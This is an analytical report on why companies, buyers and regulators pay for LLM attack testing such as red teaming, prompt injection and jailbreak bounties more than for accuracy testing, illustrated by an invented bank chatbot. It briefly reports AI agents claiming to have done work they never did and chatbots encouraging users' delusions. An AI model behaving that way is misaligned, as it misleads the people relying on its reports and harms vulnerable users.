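Companies rarely publish which department pays for a testing tool, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Some comes from technology resellers. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) describes surging demand for products that secure AI applications and agents. The vice president for cybersecurity at Presidio, a New York reseller, said that when the team chooses AI security start-ups to offer its clients, it looks for those that solve a pressing customer problem.

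CrowdStrike and Zscaler, which have both acquired red-teaming vendors, sell mainly to security departments, which suggests that these departments also buy red-teaming tools. Confident AI aims its red-teaming product, but none of its other products, at security and compliance staff.

Security teams are also convenient customers. They already pay for penetration tests of ordinary software, so a similar test of a chatbot fits an existing budget. They have standard scales for ranking flaws, and in many companies they can delay a launch.

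Responsibility for a misleading answer is less clear. The engineers who built the chatbot, the savings department, customer service or the lawyers could be responsible for the bank's reply about savings, and each might assume that another was checking it. Banks have staff who review advertisements for misleading claims and who would probably spot the missing withdrawal charge at once. But they are used to approving a finished text, and a chatbot writes a new answer for every customer.

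### What one buyer asks for

Government buyers publish the questions they send to AI vendors, but private companies seldom do. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells purchasing staff how to buy AI systems. The department wrote it to carry out a White House policy on truthful AI, so it probably gives accuracy more weight than most buyers' documents do.

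| Stage | Security | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before purchase | One of eight listed topics | Not a listed topic, though data quality is |
| Approval of high-impact systems | The information office must approve cybersecurity | No separate approval |
| Request to vendors | Security design and certifications | Minimum accuracy thresholds |
| Testing before use | Security vulnerabilities | Accuracy |
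| During the contract | Audit logs, protection against manipulation | Yearly re-checks, free corrections of repeated errors |

This buyer asks for both security and accuracy, and its accuracy requirements are substantial, but the two differ in who must approve the purchase. A high-impact system needs cybersecurity approval from a particular office, a legal review and, where relevant, a privacy review. The department's chief AI officer must also agree and may well consider accuracy, but no office is dedicated to it. The instructions also leave accuracy thresholds to be set in each contract.

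The department's standard contract clause comes unusually close to covering the bank's Wednesday reply. If the government notifies a contractor of repeated "inaccurate or misleading outputs", the contractor must take reasonable steps to correct them at no extra cost. But this duty begins only after someone in the government notices the pattern.

Reporting deadlines differ too. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, published a draft AI contract clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have required contractors to report a security incident within 72 hours and send daily updates until it was resolved, but given them seven days to report a change to the service that made answers materially less truthful. The draft set no deadline for reporting repeated false answers from an unchanged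 system.

### Acquisitions and funding

In the year to November 2026, larger companies bought or agreed to buy four red-teaming vendors: SPLX, Promptfoo, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode. Investors also put large sums into firms that test or protect AI systems. But vendors of evaluation and monitoring software have attracted money as well, as this selection of deals shows:

| Date | Company | Main business | Deal | Reported sum |
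|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks* | | | | |
| November 2025 | SPLX | Red teaming | Zscaler bought it | – |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | Red teaming and evaluation | OpenAI agreed to buy it | – |
| June 2026 | Straiker | Attack tests and protection for agents | Funding | $64 million |
| August 2026 | Enkrypt AI | AI security and compliance | Anaconda bought it | – |
| August 2026 | Alice | Red teaming and protection | Funding | $140 million |
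| September 2026 | HiddenLayer | Protection of AI systems in use | Funding | $100 million |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | Attack tests | CrowdStrike agreed to buy it | $95 million |
| *Answer quality* | | | | |
| February 2025 | Arize AI | Monitoring and evaluation | Funding | $70 million |
| March 2025 | Weights & Biases | Tools for training and evaluating models | CoreWeave agreed to buy it | $1.7 billion |
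| February 2026 | Braintrust | Evaluation | Funding | $80 million |
| November 2026 | Fiddler | Monitoring and evaluation of agents | CrowdStrike agreed to buy it | $400 million |

The four known sums for attack-focused companies add up to $399 million, about the reported price of Fiddler alone. Purchase prices and investments measure different things. Weights & Biases is also best known for tools that help developers train models, so its price is weak evidence of demand for accuracy tests. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that investors ignore answer quality.

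The buyers' descriptions of their purchases are more informative than the sums. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Promptfoo deal, it listed the risks the software would help companies find: prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools, and agents that break policy. The list did not include false answers, although Promptfoo has 24 plugins for them. OpenAI also promised records that would help companies meet growing expectations on governance and compliance. OpenAI says more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use Promptfoo's tools.

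Alice began by cataloguing the worst material on the internet. Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, reports that Alice's researchers now look for jailbreaks, prompt injection and unintended behaviour before a model is released. Companies that later use the model can run simulated attacks to find data leaks and breaches of their own policies. SentinelOne, a security company that sells to the same customers, is one of Alice's new investors. HiddenLayer has a similar focus and plans to spend its new funding on protecting AI agents in use, including those that write code, according to Arghire (2026) in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports that Anaconda, whose software many Python programmers use, bought Enkrypt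 AI to add security, governance and compliance to its platform.

CrowdStrike's purchase of Fiddler stands out among these deals because a security company is paying about four times as much for a monitoring tool as for an attack-testing one. Otto (2026) explains in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* that AI agents can hold valid passwords and use approved tools yet still make bad decisions or claim to have done work they never did. Fiddler flags made-up answers and keeps records that auditors can use. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, expects regulators and company boards to ask what an agent did, and has called safety a bigger opportunity than keeping attackers out.

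That suggests security budgets may start to pay for some tests of honesty, especially for agents. But a security company may change what the product is for. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, says the same Fiddler software finds malicious code and leaks of training data and blocks harmful prompts and outputs, but does not mention made-up answers. A security team that bought it for those reasons might never turn on the accuracy checks.

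### Bug bounties

In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws in its products. The big developers' programmes show which failures they have been willing to pay strangers to find:

| Programme | What it paid for | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general programme, opened in April 2023 | Security flaws in its services | Jailbreaks and hallucinations without a security effect |
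| Google's AI programme, opened in October 2025 | Attacks with a security effect, such as making an assistant act without permission | Jailbreaks and problems with the content of replies |
| Microsoft's programme for Copilot | Manipulation of the AI with a security effect | Manipulation that affects only the person doing it |
| Anthropic's safety programme, as of May 2025 | Jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards across many dangerous requests, up to $25,000 | Ordinary false answers |

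None of these programmes paid for ordinary hallucinations, and most didn't pay for ordinary jailbreaks either. OpenAI has run separate contests for jailbreaks that give access to dangerous biological information. Developers seem willing to pay when an attack affects someone else's account or data, or when a jailbreak could help someone cause a catastrophe. Red-teaming products test for a wider set of failures.

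OpenAI said it left out the content of replies because such problems are not separate bugs that an engineer can fix one at a time. This is a fair point about single false answers, since anyone could collect hundreds of them in an afternoon and paying for each would achieve little. It is weaker for a mistake the chatbot repeats. The bank could offer a reward to anyone who finds a common question that gets a misleading reply in at least eight of ten tries. Its staff could then check the claim and correct the instructions or document that caused the misleading reply.

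### The US government asks for truthful models

The US federal government, a very large buyer, has asked for accuracy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

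The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in a memorandum known as M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets two levels of evidence:

| Level | What the vendor supplies |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model | Rules on acceptable use; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; a way to report answers that break the principles |
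| Enhanced, if the agency wants more | Steps taken in training to make answers factual; the model's standing instructions; results of bias tests; benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy; features such as citing sources; changes made by other companies |

The minimum level requires no new test, because large developers already publish most of these documents. The enhanced level calls for scores but doesn't specify a benchmark or a pass mark, so a vendor can choose a test its model does well on. The memorandum also mentions red teaming, but as a way to look for biased answers.

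The memorandum is stricter about contract terms than about evidence of compliance. Agencies should make the main requirements a condition of payment and be able to end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it, and it doesn't apply to national security systems.

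In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) welcomes the aim of the White House memorandum but criticises its enforcement. Vendors evaluate their own models, and although an earlier memorandum requires independent evaluation of AI systems, this one doesn't mention it. Users' complaints about false answers usually go to the vendor, which decides whether to act. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most major developers already had contracts.

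Her main example is Grok, xAI's model. A group of organisations, including Hickok's own, complained to the budget office that Grok had produced conspiracy theories about South Africa and cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. A White House official had told the Senate that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". By March 2026, according to Hickok, the government had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok. xAI charged each agency 42 cents under an 18-month contract, so withholding payment would hardly have been a threat, and losing the government as a customer would matter far more.

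Hickok also argues that language models have no way of determining whether something is true. Even if that were right, a buyer such as an agency could still test a model by asking it 500 questions with known answers and counting the mistakes.

### From truth-seeking to reasonable efforts

GSA spent much of 2026 turning the two principles into a standard contract clause, and each version asked for something different:

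| Version | Truthfulness | Neutrality | If the contractor falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, March | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | No favouring of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Suspension until corrected; uncapped costs of removing the system after termination |
| Second draft, June | Truthfulness principle kept | Diversity example removed | Removal costs only after written notice and a failure to correct the problem |
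| Final clause, in force from 19 October | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy; must acknowledge uncertainty | Ban on partisan judgements removed | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the second draft also required the government to share enough information for a contractor to understand why it had failed. Companies still objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 75 comments arrived by August. Palantir, which sells software that can run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. A coalition of contractors wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

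The bank could make the same complaint about the model it rents. But a contractor that can't guarantee how a model behaves can still measure how the finished product behaves and report the result. The contractor also controls the instructions and documents it adds.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's final AI contract clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" but lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors still have seven days to report a change that makes answers materially less truthful. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking.

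The government has dropped the most disputed wording and kept the accuracy requirement, but it still hasn't named a test. The final clause has been in force for less than two months, so it is too early to tell whether it will lead vendors to develop new accuracy tests. Some vendors already see a sales opportunity. For example, Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* presents the memorandum to agencies as a source of enforceable requirements for continuing oversight, the kind of oversight Fiddler's software provides.

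### Who decides what is true?

Critics of these rules worry that a government able to reject untruthful models may also decide what counts as true. The first GSA draft gave them good reason, because it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and let the government test models with benchmarks that it didn't have to disclose. An agency could have suspended a model for failing a test that the contractor had never seen, on a question with no agreed answer.

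The final wording has eased these worries but not ended them. In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) collected reactions from people who had commented on the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was relieved and thought the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement had been. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objected that "ideological content" means different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version "a better balance" but warned that even the duty to prioritise accuracy leaves officials some room to put political pressure on vendors.

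A buyer can avoid much of this problem by testing facts that its own work depends on. If a benefits agency buys a chatbot, it can check whether the replies give the right deadline, list every required document and mention the conditions for losing a payment. The answers are in the agency's regulations, and people who disagree about politics can agree on what the regulations require. Vought's memorandum gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking is likely to matter more than neutrality. An agency could check that tool by comparing each summary with the original incident report.

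A buyer can test whether a model treats both sides of a disputed question alike. The Department of Energy asks for "prompt-pair" tests where feasible. A tester might ask for the best arguments for a tax cut, then the best against it, and compare the length, quality and tone of the replies. The department doesn't have to decide whether taxes should fall to make this comparison. But as with other flip tests, equal treatment doesn't prove that either answer is accurate.

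The harder problem is deciding which questions are disputed. An administration could treat a well-established scientific finding as opinion, or an opinion as fact. Publishing the test questions and the sources of the answers would make this easier to spot, but vendors could then train their models on those questions. An agency could instead publish most of its questions and let an independent auditor examine the rest. Politics could still influence the tests, but outsiders could see where it had done so.

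Most companies don't face this dispute. For example, a bank wants its chatbot to describe a savings account correctly, and the bank wrote the account's terms itself.

### When a misleading answer raises sales

Federal agencies have an incentive to want accurate AI answers that many companies lack, because their own employees rely on those answers. A company that buys an AI assistant for its staff has the same incentive, because it bears the loss when they trust a wrong answer and make a mistake. This may be one reason people spend money on evaluation tools. When a bank runs a customer-service chatbot, however, the bank chooses the tests and the customer bears most of the loss from a wrong answer.

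The bank may even profit from the misleading reply. With the invented figures used earlier, including 15,000 a year in complaint costs for 2,000 misled customers, it gains 42.50 from each of them:

| For each misled customer | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal charge | +200.00 |
| Interest paid | −150.00 |
| Expected cost of complaints and claims | −7.50 |
| Total | +42.50 |

The bank can also lend out the deposit for six months, so its real gain is probably larger. A data leak earns the bank nothing. A test for leaks protects both the bank and its customers, while an effective test for this omission could reduce the bank's income.

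The bank keeps this gain only if enough customers stay. If it loses 500 in future profit for each customer who leaves, the gain disappears once about one in twelve misled customers leaves because of the reply. A bank that depends on long relationships may therefore have good commercial reasons to correct the answer, while a company that sells to each customer only once has less future profit to lose.

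This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. The marketing team might compare two versions of the chatbot and keep the one that opens more accounts, which could easily be the one that leaves out the withdrawal charge. Sales would look healthy, so managers would have no obvious reason to order a test.

Some wrong answers cost the company money. Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund that the airline didn't want to pay, and a chatbot can also quote too low a price. If commercial interest shapes testing, we would expect companies to look for invented discounts and policies before missing charges. Enkrypt AI's catalogue fits this pattern, since it covers wrong prices and made-up policies but has no category for true answers that leave out a cost.

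That is only one vendor's catalogue, and an incentive to overlook misleading answers doesn't prove that companies overlook them on purpose. Many would correct a misleading answer once they learned of it. But people whose bonuses depend on new accounts are poorly placed to look for one. The bank's advertising reviewers would be a better choice, if somebody gave them a sample of the chatbot's replies and a budget for testing the rest.

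## What do laws and standards require companies to test?

The bank's advertising reviewers follow rules on what a bank must tell its customers, but few laws require the bank to test its chatbot's answers. Voluntary lists of risks have influenced testing tools more than laws have, because vendors turn the lists into ready-made tests. Security specialists write the best-known list. Vendors have also built tests for a few older laws that specify what a company must disclose, for example on phone bills.

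### How a list becomes a product feature

OWASP, whose risk list IBM uses to label its attacks, publishes a Top 10 of security risks for applications built on language models. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the list first appeared in 2023, and security teams use it as a checklist for red teaming. Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* shows how an entry ends up in a buyer's report:

1. OWASP names a risk. The ninth entry in its 2025 edition is "Misinformation".
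2. Promptfoo maps plugins to that entry, in this case the ones for hallucination and overreliance.
3. A user picks the OWASP preset from a menu, and the software runs the plugins for all ten entries.
4. The results appear in a "report card" that lists the ten risks and their severity.

A manager at the bank could read too much into this report card, as with IBM's labels. Promptfoo's two plugins rely on trick questions, so neither would elicit Wednesday's reply about savings.

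OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines misinformation as false or misleading information that appears credible, and cites the Air Canada case. One of the two scenarios it lists under "Example Attack Scenarios" has no attacker, only a medical chatbot that harms patients by giving poor information.

The entry loses some of its meaning when vendors turn it into tests:

| Product | What it tests under "Misinformation" |
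|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Invented facts; acceptance of a user's mistake |
| DeepEval's red-teaming module | Factual errors, unsupported claims, false expertise, discrediting competitors |
| IBM watsonx Orchestrate | Six ways of manipulating an agent |

The first three items that Confident AI's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* lists for DeepEval closely match three of the four headings under which OWASP gives examples of misinformation. This is good evidence that the wording of a list can determine what a product tests. OWASP mentions incomplete information only as a cause of misinformation and gives it no heading, and DeepEval has no test for it.

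Promptfoo acknowledges its plugins' limits and, in a note in the same guide, recommends its separate evaluation tools for checking specific facts. But the person who reads the report card may never see that note.

### Votes and incidents in the 2026 list

In OWASP's new edition, published in August 2026, misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. Its definition now covers "incorrect, incomplete, unsupported, or misleading information" that is credible enough to influence a decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The bank's reply fits this definition because it was incomplete and misleading. The first edition called the risk "Overreliance", which OWASP's *LLM09* described as people or systems trusting wrong output without checking it. Over three editions, the emphasis has moved from the user's misplaced trust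 to the quality of the answer.

OWASP based earlier editions on the judgement of security practitioners. For the new one, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The biggest difference between the two was over misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

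The weighting matters a great deal for an entry like this. Suppose a risk comes ninth in the vote and first in the incident record, and the final order depends on a weighted average of the two places:

0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7

With equal weights, the average would be 5. These rankings are made up, and OWASP's calculation may work differently, but a vote with three quarters of the weight can lower the position of a risk that ranks first in the record.

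OWASP trusts the vote more because its project leaders worry that one unusual year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, according to ReversingLabs, a software-security company. The leaders also argue that prompt injection causes few recorded incidents because companies work hard to stop it. That is plausible, but companies also work hard to stop data leaks, which rank high in both the vote and the incident record. Prompt injection may also be undercounted because the database may record only the leak when an injection causes one.

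Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* goes further and argues that practitioners are "calibrated to attacker-driven risk" while the most expensive failures have no attacker. The claim about practitioners fits the gap between the vote and the incidents, but the claim about expense doesn't follow, because a count of incidents doesn't show what each one cost.

The people who vote are security specialists, and the project's sponsors are largely security companies. F5 and WitnessAI were among the four sponsors that joined in September, according to OWASP (2026). The project also runs a directory of security products, and Promptfoo advertises its listing there. A list by and for security teams will naturally give most of its places to attacks, which doesn't make the ranking dishonest. Even its case for taking misinformation more seriously is mostly about AI agents. Invicti's example is a coding assistant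 that reports a flaw that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. A bank customer's false belief about interest is a less obvious concern for the same readers.

An appendix to the list's 2026 edition also maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, so a vendor that has matched a test to the OWASP list can easily present the same test as evidence for several of those frameworks.

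### NIST's twelve risks

NIST, the US standards agency, gives misleading answers a larger place. Its *Generative AI Profile*, also known as AI 600-1, came out in July 2024 as a companion to its general AI Risk Management Framework. Three of its twelve risks concern what people come to believe:

- *Confabulation* is NIST's word for hallucination.
- *Information integrity* includes content that doesn't distinguish fact from opinion or acknowledge uncertainty, as well as organised disinformation.
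- *Human-AI configuration* includes relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it.

Only one of the twelve, information security, is mainly about attacks, though data privacy also matters to security teams. If vendors had built their products from this list, those products might well include more tests for false beliefs than for prompt injection.

Promptfoo instead built its NIST preset from the general framework, which asks companies to measure several qualities of an AI system. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* maps 19 plugins to 20 of the framework's measures. The table shows four of them, with NIST's own subject for each:

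| NIST measure | Subject | Promptfoo's plugins |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Validity and reliability | Excessive agency |
| 2.7 | Security and resilience | Cybercrime and two kinds of code injection |
| 2.8 | Transparency and accountability | Three tests of access control |
| 2.10 | Privacy | Five tests for private data |

A test for excessive agency checks whether a model takes too much initiative or misunderstands its own capabilities, which is a small part of being reliable. Promptfoo's page describes the subject of measure 2.8 as privacy and data protection, which explains the access-control tests but isn't what NIST wrote.

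The NIST preset doesn't include the hallucination and overreliance plugins. The only epistemic plugin among its 19 is the misinformation plugin, which checks whether a model refuses to write falsehoods on request. A company could therefore run every test in the preset without checking whether its chatbot makes things up. *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks*, the documentation for another testing product, pairs the first NIST measure with excessive agency and misinformation, as Promptfoo does.

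The wording of NIST's profile partly explains why its security items led to more tests than its reliability items. For security, it suggests red teaming against named attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, and a vendor can write a module for each. For reliability, it suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output and not generalising from a few anecdotes. Source checking is harder to turn into a module because somebody has to read the sources, which differ for every deployer.

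NIST has since taken a more direct approach in one evaluation, which used a category called "interaction style" to record whether users could perceive an answer as confident, persuasive or "non-forthcoming". The last term fairly describes the bank's reply. So a standards body can define this kind of failure, but a vendor would still have to turn the definition into a test.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy as well as cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

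The article is more specific about attacks than about errors. It names several kinds of attack that a system must withstand where relevant, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. For accuracy, it leaves the choice of measure largely open and directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to begin. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

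| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and cybersecurity of stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Adversarial testing of the largest general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Already applies |

The amendment thus postponed the accuracy duty, while a duty to do adversarial testing stayed in force. The delay applies equally to the cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems, so it doesn't favour testing for attacks within that category. Data Protection Report notes that the extra time should allow Europe's standards committee to finish the technical standards. Those standards will set out how companies can comply, and they could give vendors a more precise accuracy requirement to build tests for.

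The bank's savings chatbot probably isn't high-risk in any case, because it only answers questions about an account. The bank must tell customers they are talking to an AI system, but Article 15 wouldn't require the bank to test the answers. A chatbot that decided who could borrow money would probably be high-risk.

The adversarial-testing duty applies to developers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale. One way for them to comply is to follow an EU code of practice published in July 2025, whose signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and *harmful manipulation*. Harmful manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through methods such as deception. It could include a model secretly pushing millions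 of voters towards one party, but would not include a careless summary of a savings account.

The Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Promptfoo's *EU AI Act* covers the part of the Act on "subliminal manipulation" with three plugins. One of them, "hijacking", checks whether a user can divert the system from its intended purpose. It does not test whether the system manipulates people, which is what the Act bans.

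Promptfoo's tests for high-risk systems have a similar emphasis. Six of the eight areas include tests for personal data, but only two, education and justice, include the hallucination plugin. The preset for essential services, which include credit assessment, covers private data and excessive agency. Promptfoo has no preset for Article 15, so a bank that ran the whole collection on its lending system could still have no evidence that the system meets the accuracy duty.

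### Texas and California

Texas rewards red teaming more than the EU does. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain aims, such as encouraging self-harm or crime, or discriminating unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company first gets 60 days to correct a violation.

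A company can defend itself if it discovered the violation through feedback from other people or through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". An internal review also counts if the company substantially follows NIST's *Generative AI Profile* or another recognised framework.

The defence gives companies a legal reason to buy red-teaming software. The word "including" means other tests count too, so a bank could rely on a quality test that revealed a violation. But the law names only adversarial methods, so cautious lawyers will tend to recommend those. The NIST option does more to encourage accuracy, because companies that follow the profile have to deal with confabulation.

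The Texas law probably has little effect on misleading answers, because it has no general ban on them. It prohibits only certain aims, so the bank would need no defence under it for accidentally leaving out information about a savings account. Texas's ordinary consumer protection law is a greater concern, as it was for the medical company Pieces.

California has two relevant laws, both in effect since January 2026, but neither requires tests for ordinary misleading answers. One requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that helps to kill more than 50 people. The other covers "companion" chatbots, which offer users a relationship, but not chatbots used only for customer service. Operators of companion chatbots must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could think otherwise.

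### The attorneys general's letter

The clearest official demand for tests of misleading answers came from state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law. In December 2025, more than 40 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter followed reports that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions or suicidal thoughts, and that some of these cases had ended in death.

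The attorneys general asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release. They also wanted independent auditors to be able to examine the models and publish their findings without the company's approval. They asked the companies to tell users if a chatbot had exposed them to harmful outputs of this kind, much as companies do after a data breach.

That last request would create a duty to notify customers about misleading answers, like the duty that makes data leaks expensive. If the bank had to write to all 2,000 misled savings customers, many more of them would complain, and a test that prevented the mistake would look much cheaper by comparison.

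The letter gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to its requests, but it is not a law and couldn't by itself make them test anything. The attorneys general did warn that the companies might be breaking existing laws, which gives the requests some force.

Developers have since responded unevenly in their model cards. xAI's card covers sycophancy, but the main chapters of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra have no heading for it, so the public can't easily tell whether OpenAI tested for it.

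Enforcement has focused on severe harm, especially to children. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, accusing it of endangering young users. Such cases give makers of companion apps a strong reason to test for sycophancy. A bank whose chatbot is too positive about a savings account is much less likely to face enforcement.

### The Federal Trade Commission

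The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, already has a legal standard that fits misleading answers. Under its 1983 policy on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and if it is *material*, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. So a true sentence can be deceptive because of what it leaves out.

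The bank's reply appears to meet this standard, because the withdrawal charge would probably have changed the customer's decision. The FTC doesn't regulate banks, but US banking regulators apply a very similar test.

The FTC has said that AI gets no exemption from existing law. Its best-known cases, though, concern what companies claimed about their AI products:

| Company | What it advertised | What the FTC alleged |
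|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's |
| Workado | 98% accuracy at detecting AI-written text | An independent test found 53% |

DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Both cases give companies a reason to test accuracy before they advertise it. They offer less guidance to a bank that makes no claims about its chatbot's accuracy, although the chatbot's answers about the bank's products are also claims to consumers.

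In September 2025, the FTC also ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The orders may lead to legal cases, but they don't set a testing standard.

Since then, federal policy has focused partly on limiting state rules. In December 2025, President Trump directed the FTC to explain how the law on deception applies to AI, and when it overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. The concern is that a state might force a model to give a less accurate answer, for example to avoid unequal results between groups. That is a different problem from an answer that leaves out an important condition even though every sentence is accurate. The same month, the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. The withdrawal suggests that the FTC is more reluctant to hold a toolmaker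 responsible for text its users request, though the bank would still be responsible for what its own chatbot tells customers.

### Disclosure rules that became tests

Older rules for particular industries have led to the tests that come closest to catching the bank's reply. Promptfoo's *Telecommunications Red-Teaming Plugins* includes a table that matches US regulations to plugins. The billing plugin follows the truth-in-billing rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Its examples of failures include a chatbot that quotes a phone plan's price without mentioning mandatory fees.

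In that example, the price may be correct and no attacker is involved. The failure is an omission that costs the customer money, as at the bank. Other plugins look for omissions too:

| Plugin | An omission it looks for | Promptfoo's severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phone bills | Mandatory fees missing from a quoted price | Medium |
| Emergency calls | Limits on calling 911 over the internet or Wi-Fi | Critical |
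| Insurance networks | Limited availability of doctors in a plan | High |

The severity ratings fit the possible harm reasonably well, since lives can depend on an emergency call. But Promptfoo rates disclosing call records as critical and omitting a fee as only medium. A phone company that fixed critical problems first would fix the misleading prices last.

The insurance plugin has a similar legal background. Promptfoo's *Insurance Red-Teaming Plugins* warns that wrong information about which doctors a plan covers can lead to surprise bills and class actions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Even well-intended laws can’t protect us from inaccurate provider directories* describes a 2016 California law and later federal rules that already required accurate lists of doctors. The medical plugin that Promptfoo ties to the US Food and Drug Administration also checks whether an AI system hides updates to its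 model or hides which groups of patients it works less well for.

These rules are useful to a vendor because they state what information matters. To build a general test for omissions, the vendor has to work out which missing facts would change a customer's decision. A billing rule already identifies mandatory fees as one of those facts.

The same could work for savings accounts. The US Truth in Savings Act of 1991 requires banks to disclose an account's annual yield and its fees. If the rate changes on a known schedule, the bank has to combine the rates into a single yield. For the invented account, ignoring compound interest, that would be:

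(5% × 3 + 1% × 9) ÷ 12 = 2%

A tester could fail any reply that mentions the opening rate of 5% without the yearly figure of 2%. The judge would only need to search for the two numbers, and a second search could check for the withdrawal charge. The Act's rules on disclosures and advertisements may not cover every chatbot reply, but a vendor could use them as a template.

Promptfoo has no plugin for this law, though it has 12 for finance. Two of those look for leaks of confidential information, and others cover subjects such as insider trading and market manipulation. A clear disclosure rule makes a test easier to build but doesn't guarantee that a vendor will build one.

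### Which came first, the tests or the rules?

If regulation had caused the concentration on attacks, we would expect the rules to come before the tools. For the most common attack tests, the order was mostly the reverse:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| September 2022 | Simon Willison names prompt injection |
| January 2023 | NIST publishes its general AI framework |
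| May 2023 | garak's code appears on GitHub |
| August 2023 | OWASP publishes its first full list for language models |
| July 2024 | NIST publishes its *Generative AI Profile* |
| January 2026 | Texas's law takes effect |
| December 2027 | The EU's first high-risk duties are due to begin |

The date for garak comes from the software index Ecosyste.ms, and the dates for NIST come from arc42's *NIST AI RMF*. The garak scanner, which looks for security weaknesses in language models, existed about three months before the OWASP list that now organises many such products. According to its documentation, garak later added labels that let users group results by OWASP entry or by the EU AI Act. Security researchers had developed the attacks and the habit of ranking them, and the lists turned that practice into a standard.

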